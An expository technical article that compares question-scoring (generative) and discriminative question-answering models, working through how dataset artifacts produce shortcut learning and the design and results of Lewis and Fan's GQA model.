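# Do Generative Question-Answering Models Resist Dataset Artifacts Better Than Discriminative Ones?

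## Dataset artifacts and two kinds of question-answering model

Question answering is the task of answering questions asked in ordinary language, usually using evidence such as a paragraph or a photograph. Researchers use it to test how well a machine understands text and images. However, a system that has seen many thousands of examples can often score well by learning accidental patterns in them, with little use of the evidence. Lewis and Fan (2019), in *Generative Question Answering*, partly attribute this to how researchers train these systems. Most systems learn only to pick the answer, but Lewis and Fan trained one to account for the whole question as well, and reported that it generalised much better from biased training data.

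### Formats and scores

Each example in this literature consists of a question q, an answer a and a context c, which is the paragraph or image the question is about. The datasets differ mainly in what an answer may look like.

In span extraction, the answer is a stretch of words in the context. Lewis and Fan ran their text experiments on the Stanford Question Answering Dataset, which Rajpurkar, Zhang and colleagues (2016) introduced in *SQuAD*. It contains 107,785 questions on 536 Wikipedia articles. Crowdworkers read a paragraph, wrote up to five questions about it and highlighted the answer to each. For example, one paragraph on the weather comes with the question "What causes precipitation to fall?", and the answer is "gravity", from the phrase "falls under gravity". A system gets no list of options and has to choose among all the spans in the paragraph, of which there are 5,050 in a paragraph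 of 100 words.

Multiple-choice answers are easier to mark and to guess. MCTest, an older collection of 660 short stories, has four options per question, so random guessing is right 25% of the time. On SQuAD, choosing a grammatical phrase at random from the paragraph gave the right answer 1.3% of the time.

Questions about images can be open-ended or multiple-choice. For *VQA* (visual question answering), Agrawal, Lu and colleagues (2015) collected 614,163 questions about 204,721 photographs and asked ten people to answer each question. In the multiple-choice version, a system picks from 18 options. In the open-ended version, an answer earns a third of a mark for each person who gave it, up to one mark. About 89% of the answers are single words, so early systems could treat the task as classification, choosing among the thousand or so most frequent answers.

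For spans, Rajpurkar and colleagues used two scores that have since become standard. Exact match (EM) is the share of predictions identical to a reference answer, ignoring punctuation and articles. F1 gives credit for partial overlap. Precision is the share of the predicted words that occur in the reference, recall is the share of the reference words that occur in the prediction, and

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

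In SQuAD, two people answered the same question with "monsoon trough" and "movement of the monsoon trough". Exact match (EM) scores this pair as zero. If the longer answer is the reference, it has four words after the article is removed, and the prediction contains two of them, so precision is 1, recall is 0.5 and F1 is about 0.67. When a question has several reference answers, the system gets its best F1 among them, and the dataset score is the average over questions. People scored 77.0% EM and 86.8% F1 on the test set, and most of their mismatches were differences like this one in where the answer starts or ends. A gap of a few EM points between two models may therefore reflect how they set answer boundaries more than how well they comprehend the text.

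### Artifacts and shortcuts

A dataset artifact is a pattern that links input to answer only because of how people collected or annotated the data. VQA has some notorious ones. The people who wrote its questions could see the image, so they tended to ask whether it contained an object, such as a clock tower, when it did. In *Making the V in VQA Matter*, Goyal, Khot and colleagues (2016) found that "tennis" is the right answer to 41% of the questions that begin "What sport is", and "2" to 39% of those that begin "How many". A program that answers "yes" to every question beginning "Do you see a", without reading further or looking at the image, is right 87% of the time.

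A shortcut is a decision rule that relies on an artifact and fails where the artifact is absent or reversed. A dataset can contain many artifacts without a particular model having learned shortcuts from them. To test whether models had learned such shortcuts, Goyal and colleagues asked crowdworkers to find, for each VQA question, a similar image with a different answer. They then took systems trained on the original data and tested them on both the old set and the new one. The winner of the 2016 VQA competition scored 60.36% on the old set and 54.22% on the new one. A model that received only the question fell from 48.21% to 41.40%.

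A model without images answers nearly half the original questions correctly, which is perhaps the more telling result. Its lower accuracy on the new set can only come from patterns in the questions that no longer predict the answers. The competition winner's result is harder to interpret, since the new images closely resembled the old ones and were probably harder to tell apart. *Don't Just Assume; Look and Answer* (2017) illustrates the mechanism with models that learn from question-answer pairs that plates tend to be white, and at test time rely on that correlation more than on the plate in the picture.

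In one of Lewis and Fan's two examples, a model memorises "green" as the answer to "What colour is the grass?" and never uses the image. This example fits the definition above only loosely, because grass is usually green; the pattern comes partly from the world and partly from which photographs and questions went into the dataset. Goyal and colleagues had the same difficulty when their crowdworkers could not find a suitable second image for 22% of the questions, including questions about the colour of a banana. Still, a model that has memorised the rule will call a dry lawn green. Lewis and Fan use the grass question only as an illustration. Their image experiments used CLEVR, a set of pictures of simple objects with automatically generated questions, and their experiments on biased training data used SQuAD.

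The other example, from SQuAD, is cleaner. A paragraph about the filming of a James Bond film in Mexico City includes a claim that the film-makers had altered the script to please the Mexican authorities, and a denial by the producer Michael G. Wilson. The question is which Bond producer would not confirm the claim. Because the paragraph names only one producer, a model can answer correctly by matching "Which Bond producer" to his name, without connecting "denied" with "would not confirm" or working out what the denial was about. This shortcut would no longer identify the answer if the paragraph named a second producer.

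An ordinary test set will not expose such a rule, because researchers usually split one collection of data into training and test sets, so the test questions carry the same artifacts as the training questions. Researchers call a score on test data from the same source in-distribution, and a score on data from a different source, or with the artifacts removed or reversed, out-of-distribution. *Can Question Generation Debias Question Answering Models?* (2021) notes that pretrained language models such as BERT exceeded the human score on SQuAD's leaderboard but lacked robustness.

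Dataset artifacts also occur outside question answering. In natural language inference, a model decides whether one sentence, the premise, supports another, the hypothesis, contradicts it or does neither. Asael, Ziegler and Belinkov (2022) note in *A Generative Approach for Mitigating Structural Biases in Natural Language Inference* that negation words in the hypothesis are correlated with the label "contradiction", so a model can often guess the label without the premise. They list similar one-sided patterns in reading comprehension and fact verification.

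### Two models with the same best answer

A discriminative model learns p(a|q,c), the probability of an answer given the question and the context. Training raises the probability of the right answer, and the question only ever serves as input. A question-scoring model learns the probability of question and answer together, in two pieces:

p(q,a|c) = p(a|c) × p(q|a,c).

The factor p(a|c) is the answer prior, the probability of each candidate answer without the question. For a paragraph of text, it is an estimate of which phrases people tend to ask about. The factor p(q|a,c) is the probability that someone would ask this question, word for word, if the answer were a. To answer a question, the model multiplies the two numbers for each candidate and returns the candidate with the largest product.

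If the probabilities are exact, the discriminative model returns the same candidate. The rules of probability allow the joint term to split the other way as well:

p(q,a|c) = p(q|c) × p(a|q,c).

The factor p(q|c) does not depend on the answer, so for a given question it is the same for every candidate. Ranking the candidates by p(q,a|c) therefore gives the same order as ranking them by p(a|q,c). Lewis and Fan make this point in a footnote.

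Suppose the Bond paragraph names Wilson and another producer, with prior probabilities of 0.3 for Wilson and 0.7 for the other producer. Suppose the question has probability 0.04 if the answer is Wilson and 0.01 if it is the other producer. (Real questions have far smaller probabilities, but only the ratio matters.) The products are 0.012 for Wilson and 0.007 for the other producer, so Wilson is the more probable answer despite his lower prior. Dividing each product by their sum, 0.019, gives p(a|q,c), which is 0.63 for Wilson and 0.37 for the other producer. An exact discriminative model would assign the same two probabilities.

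Bayes' rule therefore provides no resistance to artifacts. Any difference between the models has to come from learning, where the data are finite, the networks are imperfect and the two training objectives reward different things. Lewis and Fan's explanation is that a discriminative model has little left to learn once any clue makes the answer likely, whereas a question-scoring model still has to predict the rest of the question. Even exact probabilities would not settle the hard cases. If every training paragraph names a single producer, the training data do not determine anything about paragraphs that name two, and each model has to extrapolate from what it happened to learn.

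The same construction works for classification, where it is usually called a generative classifier. It learns p(x|y), the probability of the input x given the label y, and uses Bayes' rule to predict the label. Asael and colleagues build one for natural language inference.

### Two meanings of "generative"

Lewis and Fan call their model generative because it assigns a probability to the question. When it answers, it computes how probable each candidate answer makes the given question, so it doesn't need to write any text.

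Many other researchers use the word for a model that writes out its answer. *Robust Visual Question Answering* (2023), a survey, defines generative VQA as predicting the answer token by token (a token is a word or a piece of one) from the image and the question, and contrasts it with discriminative VQA, which treats the task as classification. On the definitions used here both are discriminative. A model that writes a three-word answer computes

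p(a|q,c) = p(a₁|q,c) × p(a₂|a₁,q,c) × p(a₃|a₁,a₂,q,c),

where a₁, a₂ and a₃ are the words of the answer. That is still the probability of an answer given a question, in instalments.

| Model | What it learns | How it answers | Generative in what sense |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extractive reader | p(a\|q,c) | Selects the start and end of a span in the context | Neither |
| Answer-generating reader | p(a\|q,c) | Writes the answer word by word | Writes the answer |
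| Question-scoring model | p(a\|c) and p(q\|a,c) | Picks the candidate that best explains the question | Scores the question |

A chatbot answering a prompt is generative only in the sense that it writes its answer, taking the question as given. Someone could use the same language model for question scoring by putting each candidate answer in the prompt and measuring how probable the question becomes, but ordinary chat doesn't do this. If an answer-generating reader outperforms an extractive one, that is not evidence for Lewis and Fan's claim.

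### Noisy-channel origins

The idea of scoring the question comes from machine translation. In the early 1990s, researchers at IBM treated a French sentence as if it were an English one that had been garbled by a noisy channel. To translate it, a system looks for an English sentence that is probable in itself and could plausibly have turned into the French one. A question-scoring model takes the same approach, with the question in place of the French sentence and the answer in place of the English one. Lewis and Fan name the IBM work as their inspiration.

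Echihabi and Marcu (2003), in *A Noisy-Channel Approach to Question Answering*, applied the method to short factual questions. España-Bonet and Comas (2012) describe how it worked in *Full Machine Translation for Factoid Question Answering*. A search engine fetched sentences that might contain the answer. The system parsed each one and reduced it to relevant words and grammatical tags, which brought it closer to the length of a question. It then placed an answer tag at every suitable position, one at a time, so that each sentence yielded several candidates. Finally, a translation model trained on pairs of questions and answers rated how likely each candidate was to "translate" into the question. Echihabi and Marcu reported that their system beat a leading rule-based system with similar resources.

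It lacked an answer prior, as Lewis and Fan point out. Soricut and Brill (2006), in *Automatic question answering using the web*, used a language model as a prior to mark down candidates of the wrong length or poor form. They trained their system on about a million question-answer pairs from the web's lists of frequently asked questions. On 115 test questions, with half marks for partly right answers, the best version scored 0.38, against 0.23 for a method that counted shared phrases. The prior did not always outweigh how well a passage accounted for the words of the question. Asked "What are private and public keys?", the system returned a passage that accounted for those words very well but explained very little, and that opened by repeating "Private and public keys" twice.

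Wang, Smith and Mitamura (2007), in *What is the Jeopardy Model?*, named their model after the television quiz in which contestants hear the answer and supply the question. They gave every candidate answer the same prior probability, so the ranking depended only on p(q|a), the probability of the question given the answer. They argued that it is easier to model how a sentence loses information than how it gains it.

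Echihabi and Marcu liked having one mathematical framework for many kinds of resource, and Soricut and Brill wanted to bridge the gap between the vocabulary of questions and that of answers. These reasons had little to do with artifacts, but the failures the researchers worried about look similar to those that artifacts cause. Wang and colleagues repeat an example from Echihabi and Marcu in which the question is "Who is the leader of France?". A system that matches words will choose Henri Hadjenberg, because a sentence about him as the leader of France's Jewish community contains every keyword in the right order. The correct answer is in a sentence about the French President Jacques Chirac, which contains neither "leader" nor "France".

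In 2019, Lewis and Fan added the claim that training a model to explain the question makes it less likely to learn shortcut rules like these. The question is whether a question-scoring model and a discriminative model trained on the same flawed data differ in how many shortcuts they take, and whether the question-scoring model still answers well enough to justify using it.

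## Why scoring the whole question might discourage shortcuts

Lewis and Fan attribute the difference between the two models to the loss, the quantity that training reduces. In a discriminative model, they argue, the loss saturates once any clue makes the answer likely. The arithmetic is sound, but it bears more on what a model learns than on how it then answers.

### How the discriminative loss saturates

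A discriminative model gives every candidate answer a score, exponentiates the scores and divides each by their total to get probabilities. If s is the right answer's score and p its probability, the loss on that example is

−log p = −s + log(sum of the exponentiated scores).

Training adjusts the network's weights in proportion to the gradient of this loss, which is its rate of change. The gradient is p − 1 for the right answer's score. For each wrong answer's score, it equals that answer's probability, and these probabilities add up to 1 − p. When p is close to 1, all of these gradients are close to zero, so the example hardly changes the network.

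On the question about the Bond producer, a model that spreads its probability evenly over ten candidates has p = 0.1, a loss of 2.3 and a gradient of −0.9. If it then learns to match "Which Bond producer" to the only producer in the paragraph, and p rises to 0.99, the loss shrinks to 0.01 and the gradient to −0.01, a ninetieth of its earlier size. Working out how "denied" relates to "would not confirm" could then reduce the loss by at most another 0.01.

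Real training data usually contain some examples that contradict the shortcut. These keep their large gradients for longer, but they may not help much. *Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions* (Li, Kumar and Pathak, 2025) describes a classifier that fits most examples with the shortcut, then receives little gradient from them, and overfits to the few that remain.

This effect is called gradient starvation, a term that *On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) coined for cases where frequent features slow the learning of rarer ones. *Gradient Starvation* (2020) developed the theory for cross-entropy, the usual name for the −log p loss. In its simplest demonstration, a small network had to separate two classes of points in a plane. When no straight line could separate them, the network learned a curved boundary that used both coordinates. When the points were shifted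 slightly so that a straight line could just separate them, the network used only the horizontal coordinate. Longer training, other optimisers and the standard regularisers did not restore the curved boundary. The paper also proves that, for a simplified network with two coupled features of unequal strength, strengthening the dominant feature weakens the trained network's response to the other.

### What the question-scoring loss adds

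A question-scoring model minimises −log p(q,a|c), which splits into a term for the answer and one for each word of the question:

L = −log p(a|c) − Σₜ log p(qₜ|a,c,q₁…qₜ₋₁).

Here qₜ is the t-th word, which the model predicts from the answer, the context and the words before it. A word predicted with probability 0.05 adds 3.0 nats (natural-log units) to the loss, and the gradient with respect to its score is −0.95, even when the answer is obvious. To raise the probability of "would not confirm", the model has to use something in the paragraph that suggests it, and the best clue is "denied".

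Lewis and Fan give a similar example from CLEVR: "Is the purple thing the same shape as the large gray rubber thing?" For the picture they use, a model can correctly answer "no" from only part of the information in the question. But it cannot give the whole question a high probability without representing which objects are large, gray and rubber.

Yu, Blunsom and colleagues had already made a related argument in *The Neural Noisy Channel* (2016) about models that write translations or summaries. The words such a model has already written may predict the next one so well that the model learns too little from its input. A noisy-channel model avoids this because it has to choose an output that explains the input. Here the easy clue is in the output, whereas Lewis and Fan worry about clues in the question and context, but in both cases learning an easy prediction keeps the model from learning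 a harder one.

But a loss can be large even when the model has nothing left to learn. The person who wrote the Bond question could have used "verify" or "acknowledge" instead of "confirm". If "confirm" really is the next word in 5% of such cases, a perfect model also has a loss of 3.0 nats whenever it appears. The gradient on the score for "confirm" is −0.95 in those cases and +0.05 in the other 95%, which averages to zero. A model learns only from the part of the loss that it could still remove, so the saturation argument holds only if a good share of that part depends on the answer. Li and colleagues found that gradients stayed large when they trained a text classifier generatively, but the size of a gradient doesn't show what the model is learning.

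### Adding up the evidence

One of Lewis and Fan's illustrations uses a paragraph about gravity with an extra sentence about objects falling faster on Mars. The sentence supplies a wrong answer, a distractor, and the question word "Earth" separates the true answer from it. The following numbers are invented. Suppose the true answer has a prior of 0.3 and the distractor 0.6, and that the remaining candidates fit the question too badly to matter. Every question word is equally probable under both answers except "Earth", which has probability 0.10 under the true answer and 0.01 under the distractor. The shared words cancel, so the probability of the true answer is

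(0.3 × 0.10) / (0.3 × 0.10 + 0.6 × 0.01) = 0.030 / 0.036 = 0.83.

A single word has overturned a prior of two to one against the true answer. The same calculation for any two answers a₁ and a₂ is easier to inspect as log odds:

log [p(a₁|q,c) / p(a₂|q,c)] = log [p(a₁|c) / p(a₂|c)] + Σₜ log [p(qₜ|a₁,c,q₁…qₜ₋₁) / p(qₜ|a₂,c,q₁…qₜ₋₁)].

The prior contributes −0.69 and "Earth" contributes +2.30. The total is 1.61, or odds of five to one.

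A shortcut word contributes its full ratio to this sum, like any other word. Suppose the question also contains "fast", and that by an accident of data collection this word has probability 0.02 under the true answer and 0.20 under the distractor. It contributes −2.30, which cancels "Earth" exactly, and the probability of the true answer falls back to 0.33. The model gets the question wrong even though it has learned what "Earth" implies about the answer. The loss makes the model learn more features, but does not make it discard the shortcut.

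The model can still learn artifacts that don't involve the question through its answer prior. If answers tend to come early in a paragraph, the prior will reflect that. The model learns this prior by minimizing −log p(a|c), which saturates in the same way as the discriminative loss.

By this sum, question scoring does much better when a shortcut merely stops being informative. If the Bond paragraph named two producers, "producer" would be about equally probable under both. Its log ratio would be near zero, so the other words would determine the choice. A discriminative model that had only learned to look for a producer would have to guess. The results therefore depend a great deal on whether a test neutralises the shortcut, as a second producer does, or turns it against the right answer, as "fast" does.

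### Whether discriminative models miss the other features

The saturation argument implies that a discriminative model relies on a shortcut because it never properly learned the alternatives. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, found that this is often untrue. They used Waterbirds, a dataset of birds pasted onto backgrounds of land or water, where the task is to tell waterbirds from landbirds. In 95% of the training pictures, the background matches the bird.

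An ordinary discriminative network reached a worst-group accuracy of 73.8%, which is its accuracy on the combination of bird and background it handled worst. With the same birds against plain grey, its worst-group accuracy was 93.7%, only slightly below the 95.5% of a network trained on grey backgrounds. When the background matched the bird in every training picture, worst-group accuracy was 38.4% with the original backgrounds and 94% against grey. Evidently the networks could recognise the birds but gave the background too much weight. Retraining just the last layer, on a small set of pictures where the background was uninformative, greatly improved their worst-group accuracy.

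Kirichenko and colleagues also report that the network's class scores were roughly the sum of a score for the bird and a score for the background. This has the same form as the log-odds sum, which suggests that a discriminative network and a generative classifier can fail in the same way, when a shortcut outweighs a feature that the model has learned well.

These networks had already been trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, and may have learned about birds there. But networks without this pretraining gave similar results on pictures that stacked an easy image on top of a harder one. Kirichenko and colleagues could recover the harder feature accurately from the network unless the shortcut was both perfectly correlated with the label and far simpler. *On Feature Learning in the Presence of Spurious Correlations* (2022) likewise found that ordinary training produced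 features about as good as those from a method designed to improve accuracy on the worst-performing group. But in the theory presented in *Freeze then Train* (2022), ordinary training learns the relevant features only if they are much less noisy than the spurious ones. Starvation therefore seems to be a real problem in extreme cases, but it is a doubtful explanation for the rest.

Puli, Zhang and colleagues (2023) offer a rival explanation in *Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy*. They trained a linear classifier on 1,000 examples with one input that always equalled the label, a second that agreed with it 90% of the time but was ten times as large, and 298 inputs of noise. The classifier got every training example right, with a loss of around one billionth. On test data where the second input agreed with the label only 10% of the time, the classifier's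 accuracy was below 40%.

The classifier had a perfect feature available and did not rely on it. Puli and colleagues attribute this to cross-entropy, which leads gradient descent towards the smallest weights that classify every training example with at least a fixed margin. Because the shortcut is oversized, a small weight on it gives a large margin, and the noise inputs can be used to fit the examples it gets wrong. On this account, the problem is the direction in which training pushes the weights, so it would remain even if the gradients did not fade.

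Both explanations have proposed fixes that keep training discriminative. Puli and colleagues use losses that start to rise again once the margin on an example passes a threshold, and report less reliance on shortcuts in image and language tasks. *Gradient Starvation* proposes penalizing large output scores. So if a question-scoring model outperforms a discriminative one trained with plain cross-entropy, the reason may be that loss rather than discriminative training itself.

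### Words that do not separate the answers

Most of a question-scoring model's loss may have nothing to do with choosing the answer. Fetaya, Jacobsen and colleagues (2019) make this objection to generative image classifiers in *Understanding the Limitations of Conditional Generative Models*. With ten equally common classes, knowing the class can reduce the loss by at most log 10, or 2.3 nats, on average, while the negative log-likelihood of an image is in the thousands. A model that ignores the class can therefore have almost as low a loss as one that uses it. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, their basic generative model classified 56.8% of images correctly. Adding a classification loss raised this to 83.2% but made the model's likelihoods slightly worse.

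Chen, Inouye and Gao (2025), in *Your VAR Model is Secretly an Efficient and Explainable Generative Classifier*, suspect that a recent type of image model, which generates an image in stages from coarse to fine, also underuses the class. They did not find it as robust to changed data as other researchers had reported for diffusion models, which generate images by removing noise.

Questions are much shorter than images, and there are often more answers to choose from. A 100-word paragraph has 5,050 possible spans, so knowing the answer could reduce the loss by up to log 5,050, or 8.5 nats. A ten-word question at 3 nats a word has a loss of 30 nats. The answer could therefore account for over a quarter of the loss, though the real share will be smaller because people ask about only a few of the spans. The limit is 0.7 nats for a yes-or-no question and 1.1 for natural language inference, which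 has three labels. The objection is weaker for span extraction than for image classification, and stronger for tasks with few labels.

Lewis and Fan acknowledge that their model can become good at predicting what questions look like while ignoring how they depend on the answer. They correct this with discriminative fine-tuning, a second training stage that raises the question's probability under the right answer relative to wrong ones. Its loss is −log p(a|q,c) over a list of candidates, with the probability computed by Bayes' rule, so it saturates too. The saturation argument can therefore explain only what the model learns before fine-tuning.

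### Counting the same clue twice

A generative model also has to model the relations between its clues correctly. *An Introduction to Conditional Random Fields* (2010) illustrates this with naive Bayes, a simple generative classifier that treats the features of an input as independent given the label. If every feature appears twice in the data, the classifier becomes more confident even though it has no new information. In the gravity example, counting "Earth" twice would raise the probability of the true answer from 0.83 to 0.98. In the version with the shortcut, counting only "fast" twice would lower it from 0.33 to 0.05.

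A question-scoring model avoids the crude form of this error because it predicts each word from the words before it. If "fast" already makes "speed" likely, "speed" should add little further evidence. This holds when the probabilities are exact, but a network that has only partly learned how words depend on one another may still count some evidence twice.

*An Introduction to Conditional Random Fields* also describes a more general drawback. A generative model uses the same parameters to describe the input and to predict the label, so it may predict the label less accurately in order to describe the input more accurately. But describing the input can also smooth the model's predictions, which probably helps most when the dataset is small. This advantage would have nothing to do with saturation, but the two effects could easily be confused in an experiment on a small training set.

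### The defenders' reply and the predictions

Li and colleagues accept that learning a feature is different from relying on it, but argue that a generative classifier should give the most weight to the features that agree with the label most consistently, and that these are usually the ones researchers want it to use. The log odds show why this is plausible. If two labels are equally common, a shortcut that agrees with the label 90% of the time gives odds of 9 to 1, or 2.2 nats. A feature that agrees 99.9% of the time gives odds of 999 to 1, or 6.9 nats, so it outweighs the shortcut whenever the two conflict. In the example from Puli and colleagues, where one feature is always right, a classifier that weighted its evidence this way should rely mainly on that feature.

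The reply fails if the shortcut is more consistent than the relevant feature. Li and colleagues report that in a simple Gaussian model, the generative advantage reverses when the relevant feature becomes noisy. Language may well be noisy in this sense, because people can phrase the same question in many ways. The words that carry its meaning may then each have only a modest ratio, while an artifact may appear in every training example. Asael and colleagues prove a result for the narrower case where artifacts are confined to one part of the input, and that result depends on which part the model generates.

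If saturation is the main cause of shortcuts, the gap between the generative and discriminative models should be widest when a shortcut answers nearly every training question, and should narrow as counterexamples become more common. The discriminative model should also do badly on test questions without the shortcut, since it would have learned nothing else. If the main problem is instead that the model learns other features but gives the shortcut too much weight, as Kirichenko and colleagues suggest, removing the shortcut or retraining the last layer should restore much of its accuracy.

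The objections also imply that a question-scoring model will gain most on tests that neutralise the shortcut, and much less on tests where the shortcut favours a wrong answer. Li and colleagues' reply predicts an advantage on both, provided the relevant features are more consistent than the shortcut. The objections further predict that a question-scoring model without discriminative fine-tuning will have low accuracy on ordinary tests, especially for tasks with long inputs and few labels. Finally, they predict that a discriminative model with a better loss will close part of the gap, so an experiment must include such a model to test this.

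## Building and training a model that scores the question

Lewis and Fan named their model GQA, for generative question answering. It has an encoder that turns the paragraph's words into vectors, a small network that computes the answer prior p(a|c), and a decoder that computes the question's probability p(q|a,c). Much of the design deals with two practical problems. A paragraph contains thousands of possible answers, and the decoder has to give a sensible probability to every word of a question, including names that never occurred in training.

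### Rating the spans

Lewis and Fan trained two language models on Wikipedia text, one reading forwards and the other backwards, and then kept their weights fixed. The encoder uses the models' internal states to represent each word in the paragraph as a vector that reflects the surrounding words, much like ELMo, a popular method of the time. Two layers of LSTM, a kind of network that reads a sequence one word at a time and retains information from earlier words, adapt these vectors to the task. The encoder also marks words that occur in the article's title, and it reads the title as an extra sentence after the paragraph, because questions often mention something that only the title names.

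The vectors so far depend on neither the question nor the answer. From them, the answer prior rates every span of up to 30 words. It computes one score from the vectors of the span's first and last words and another from the span's length alone, and converts the sums into probabilities:

p(a|c) = exp(s_endpoints(a,c) + s_length(a)) / Σₐ′ exp(s_endpoints(a′,c) + s_length(a′)).

A 100-word paragraph has 2,565 such spans. Scoring them all takes little compute, since the encoder runs only once and the scoring network is small. The prior's highest-scoring span exactly matches the answer for 13.4% of SQuAD's development questions, about ten times the rate for a phrase picked at random. What people choose to ask about is therefore fairly predictable, even without the question.

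### Predicting the question word by word

To score a question, GQA encodes the paragraph a second time with one candidate answer marked in it. It adds three things to each word's vector: a tag for whether the word is in the answer, the word's distance from the answer's start and end, and the product of the word's vector with a summary vector of the answer. Three more LSTM layers process the result. If the candidate is Michael G. Wilson, the vector for "denied" can reflect that the answer is the person who denied something. Lewis and Fan argue that generative training makes such detailed encoding practical, because the model only has to encode the paragraph with the correct answer during training. A discriminative model would have to repeat the encoding for every answer it compares.

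The decoder then goes through the question from left to right and gives each word a probability. Nine blocks of layers produce each prediction. In each block, the decoder attends to the earlier question words and to the marked paragraph, taking a weighted average of their vectors with the largest weights on the most relevant ones. An LSTM layer combines the two.

Lewis and Fan regard each word as a step of reasoning, so a longer question gets more steps. The steps are visible in their image model, which has a simpler encoder and a prior over a fixed list of answers. On one CLEVR question, its decoder attended first to all the rubber objects in the picture, then to the objects left of a rubber one, and then described a brown cylinder. The model answered 97.7% of CLEVR questions correctly, compared with 76.6% for a standard discriminative model with attention and 98.9% for MAC, a discriminative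 model specialised for multi-step reasoning.

Rare words need special treatment. A discriminative model can often guess what an unfamiliar word means from its spelling, whereas a question-scoring model has to predict the word itself. If it replaced every rare word with the same "unknown" symbol, it would lose names that might separate one answer from another. GQA instead builds a vector for each word from its letters, and can copy words from the paragraph:

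p(qₜ|a,c,q₁…qₜ₋₁) = p_copy × Σᵢ αᵢ[cᵢ = qₜ] + (1 − p_copy) × p_gen(qₜ).

Here p_copy is the probability of copying, αᵢ is the decoder's attention to the i-th word of the paragraph, and the bracket equals 1 if that word is qₜ and 0 otherwise. The last factor, p_gen, is the probability of generating the word from the vocabulary. If p_copy is 0.4 and half the attention falls on "Mexico", copying alone gives that word a probability of 0.2, even if it is rare elsewhere. To make copying easier, Lewis and Fan also replaced some question words with similar ones from the paragraph, such as words with the same stem.

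But copying makes one shortcut easy to learn, because questions tend to reuse words near the answer. In an illustration by Lewis and Fan, the decoder gives "force" a higher probability when the answer is Isaac Newton than when it is Galileo, because the word appears near Newton's name. A wrong span surrounded by the question's words may score higher for the same reason. For example, the wrong answer "Henri Hadjenberg" could raise the probability of the question "Who is the leader of France?".

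### Finding the answer and what it costs

To answer a question, GQA considers only the 250 spans with the highest prior probability. It marks each one in the paragraph in turn and scores the question given that span. These candidates include a correct answer for over 98.5% of validation questions, so the pruning causes few of the model's mistakes.

Shorter candidate lists are faster to score but less accurate. Exact match (EM) on the development set is 76.8 with 250 candidates, 76.2 with 100, 74.6 with 50 and 55.7 with ten. The prior does not depend on the question, so its top ten candidates often leave out the right answer, and later steps cannot recover it. Keeping 100 candidates seems a good compromise, as it cuts question scoring by 60% and lowers EM by 0.6 points.

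Scoring every candidate still takes a lot of computation. For a ten-word question, 250 candidates require 250 encodings of the marked paragraph and 2,500 word predictions. A typical extractive reader processes the question and paragraph once and scores all start and end positions together. The candidates don't depend on one another, so a computer with enough memory can process them in parallel, but the total amount of computation stays the same.

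Noisy-channel translation is also slow. *Language Models not just for Pre-training* (2020) describes slow generation as a major obstacle and reports a roughly tenfold speed-up from using smaller channel models and scoring only part of the vocabulary. Question answering is easier in one respect, because the candidate answers are already in the paragraph, whereas a translation system has to construct its candidates. A smaller decoder would presumably speed up question answering too, if it could still distinguish between the candidate answers.

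### Making the decoder use the answer

Generative training pairs each question only with its correct answer, so the decoder can learn to ignore the answer. It is not directly trained to assign a question a lower probability when given a wrong answer, although nearly all the candidate answers it scores at test time are wrong.

In the earlier gravity example, the loss may change little when a decoder uses the answer. A decoder that ignores the answer might give "Earth" a probability of 0.05 under every candidate, for a loss of 3.0 nats on that word. One that uses the answer might give "Earth" 0.10 under the true answer, for a loss of 2.3. The difference of 0.7 nats is small beside the 30 or so for a whole question, and predicting grammar better could easily reduce the loss as much. But if the second decoder also gives "Earth" only 0.01 under the distractor about Mars, the true answer's probability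 is 0.83, compared with 0.33 for the first decoder.

Discriminative fine-tuning targets this difference directly. Lewis and Fan minimise

L = −log [p(q|a,c) p(a|c) / Σₐ′ p(q|a′,c) p(a′|c)],

where the sum runs over the 100 candidates with the highest prior probability. Anything that makes the question equally more probable under all of them cancels. In the gravity example, the decoder that ignores the answer has a loss of 1.10, and the one that uses it has a loss of 0.18.

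During fine-tuning, the prior and the first encoding of the paragraph stay fixed, which saves memory and makes training more stable. Fine-tuning therefore cannot remove artifacts from the prior, and can at most train the decoder to compensate for them. The model trains on one question at a time and skips any question whose correct answer is not among the 100 candidates.

The wrong candidates also come from the same paragraph as the right one. If every training paragraph names just one producer, none of the wrong candidates is a producer, and the decoder can reduce this loss by checking whether a candidate is the right kind of answer. Fine-tuning would then do little to prepare it for a paragraph with two producers, and anything it learns about "would not confirm" would have to come mainly from the generative stage.

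### What each part contributes

Lewis and Fan removed parts of GQA one at a time and measured the effect on SQuAD's development set.

| Version of GQA | EM | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Full model | 76.8 | 83.7 |
| No letter-based word vectors in the output | 74.3 | 81.4 |
| No fine-tuning | 72.3 | 80.1 |
| No answer marked in the paragraph encoding | 72.2 | 79.7 |
| No copying | 71.9 | 79.7 |
| No generative training | 64.5 | 72.2 |
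| Answer prior only | 13.4 | 16.1 |

GQA lost only 4.5 EM points without discriminative fine-tuning, although experience with generative image classifiers suggested it would answer poorly. The decoder had evidently learned a good deal about how questions depend on answers. This fits the earlier estimate that knowing the answer can explain a much larger share of the loss for a question than knowing the class label can for an image. Copying mattered slightly more than fine-tuning did.

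Training the same network with only the discriminative loss gave 64.5. Lewis and Fan take this as a sign that generative training teaches the model additional relationships, which fine-tuning then calibrates. They may be right, but they designed the network to generate questions, and its large decoder may be hard to train only by choosing among candidates. Networks designed for discriminative training scored much higher. The result therefore supports generative training for this network but doesn't show that it beats discriminative training in general.

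At the time of submission in September 2018, GQA scored 77.1 EM and 83.9 F1 on SQuAD's test set. The best published single model, the Reinforced Mnemonic Reader, scored 79.5 and 86.6. BiDAF with self-attention and ELMo, a discriminative reader that is a closer comparison because it also used pretrained word vectors, scored 78.6 and 85.8. QANet, trained with extra artificial data, was 0.9 EM points behind GQA but 0.7 F1 points ahead. The original BiDAF scored 68.0 and 77.3. GQA was competitive, but any robustness it offered came with a loss of two or three points on ordinary questions.

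Lewis and Fan report much higher accuracy than two discriminative readers after training on biased data, and smaller gains with distracting sentences and with whole articles. But they compared the model with and without fine-tuning only on ordinary SQuAD, so it is unclear how much of that robustness comes from each training stage.

### Prompting a pretrained language model

A pretrained language model can now score a question without a purpose-built network. With each candidate answer placed in the prompt, it needs only one pass per candidate because the question is already known. Adding log p(a|c) to the question's log probability gives the same score as in GQA, but this requires the prior and a list of candidates. If an ordinary discriminative reader supplies the list, its shortcuts may eliminate the right answer before scoring begins.

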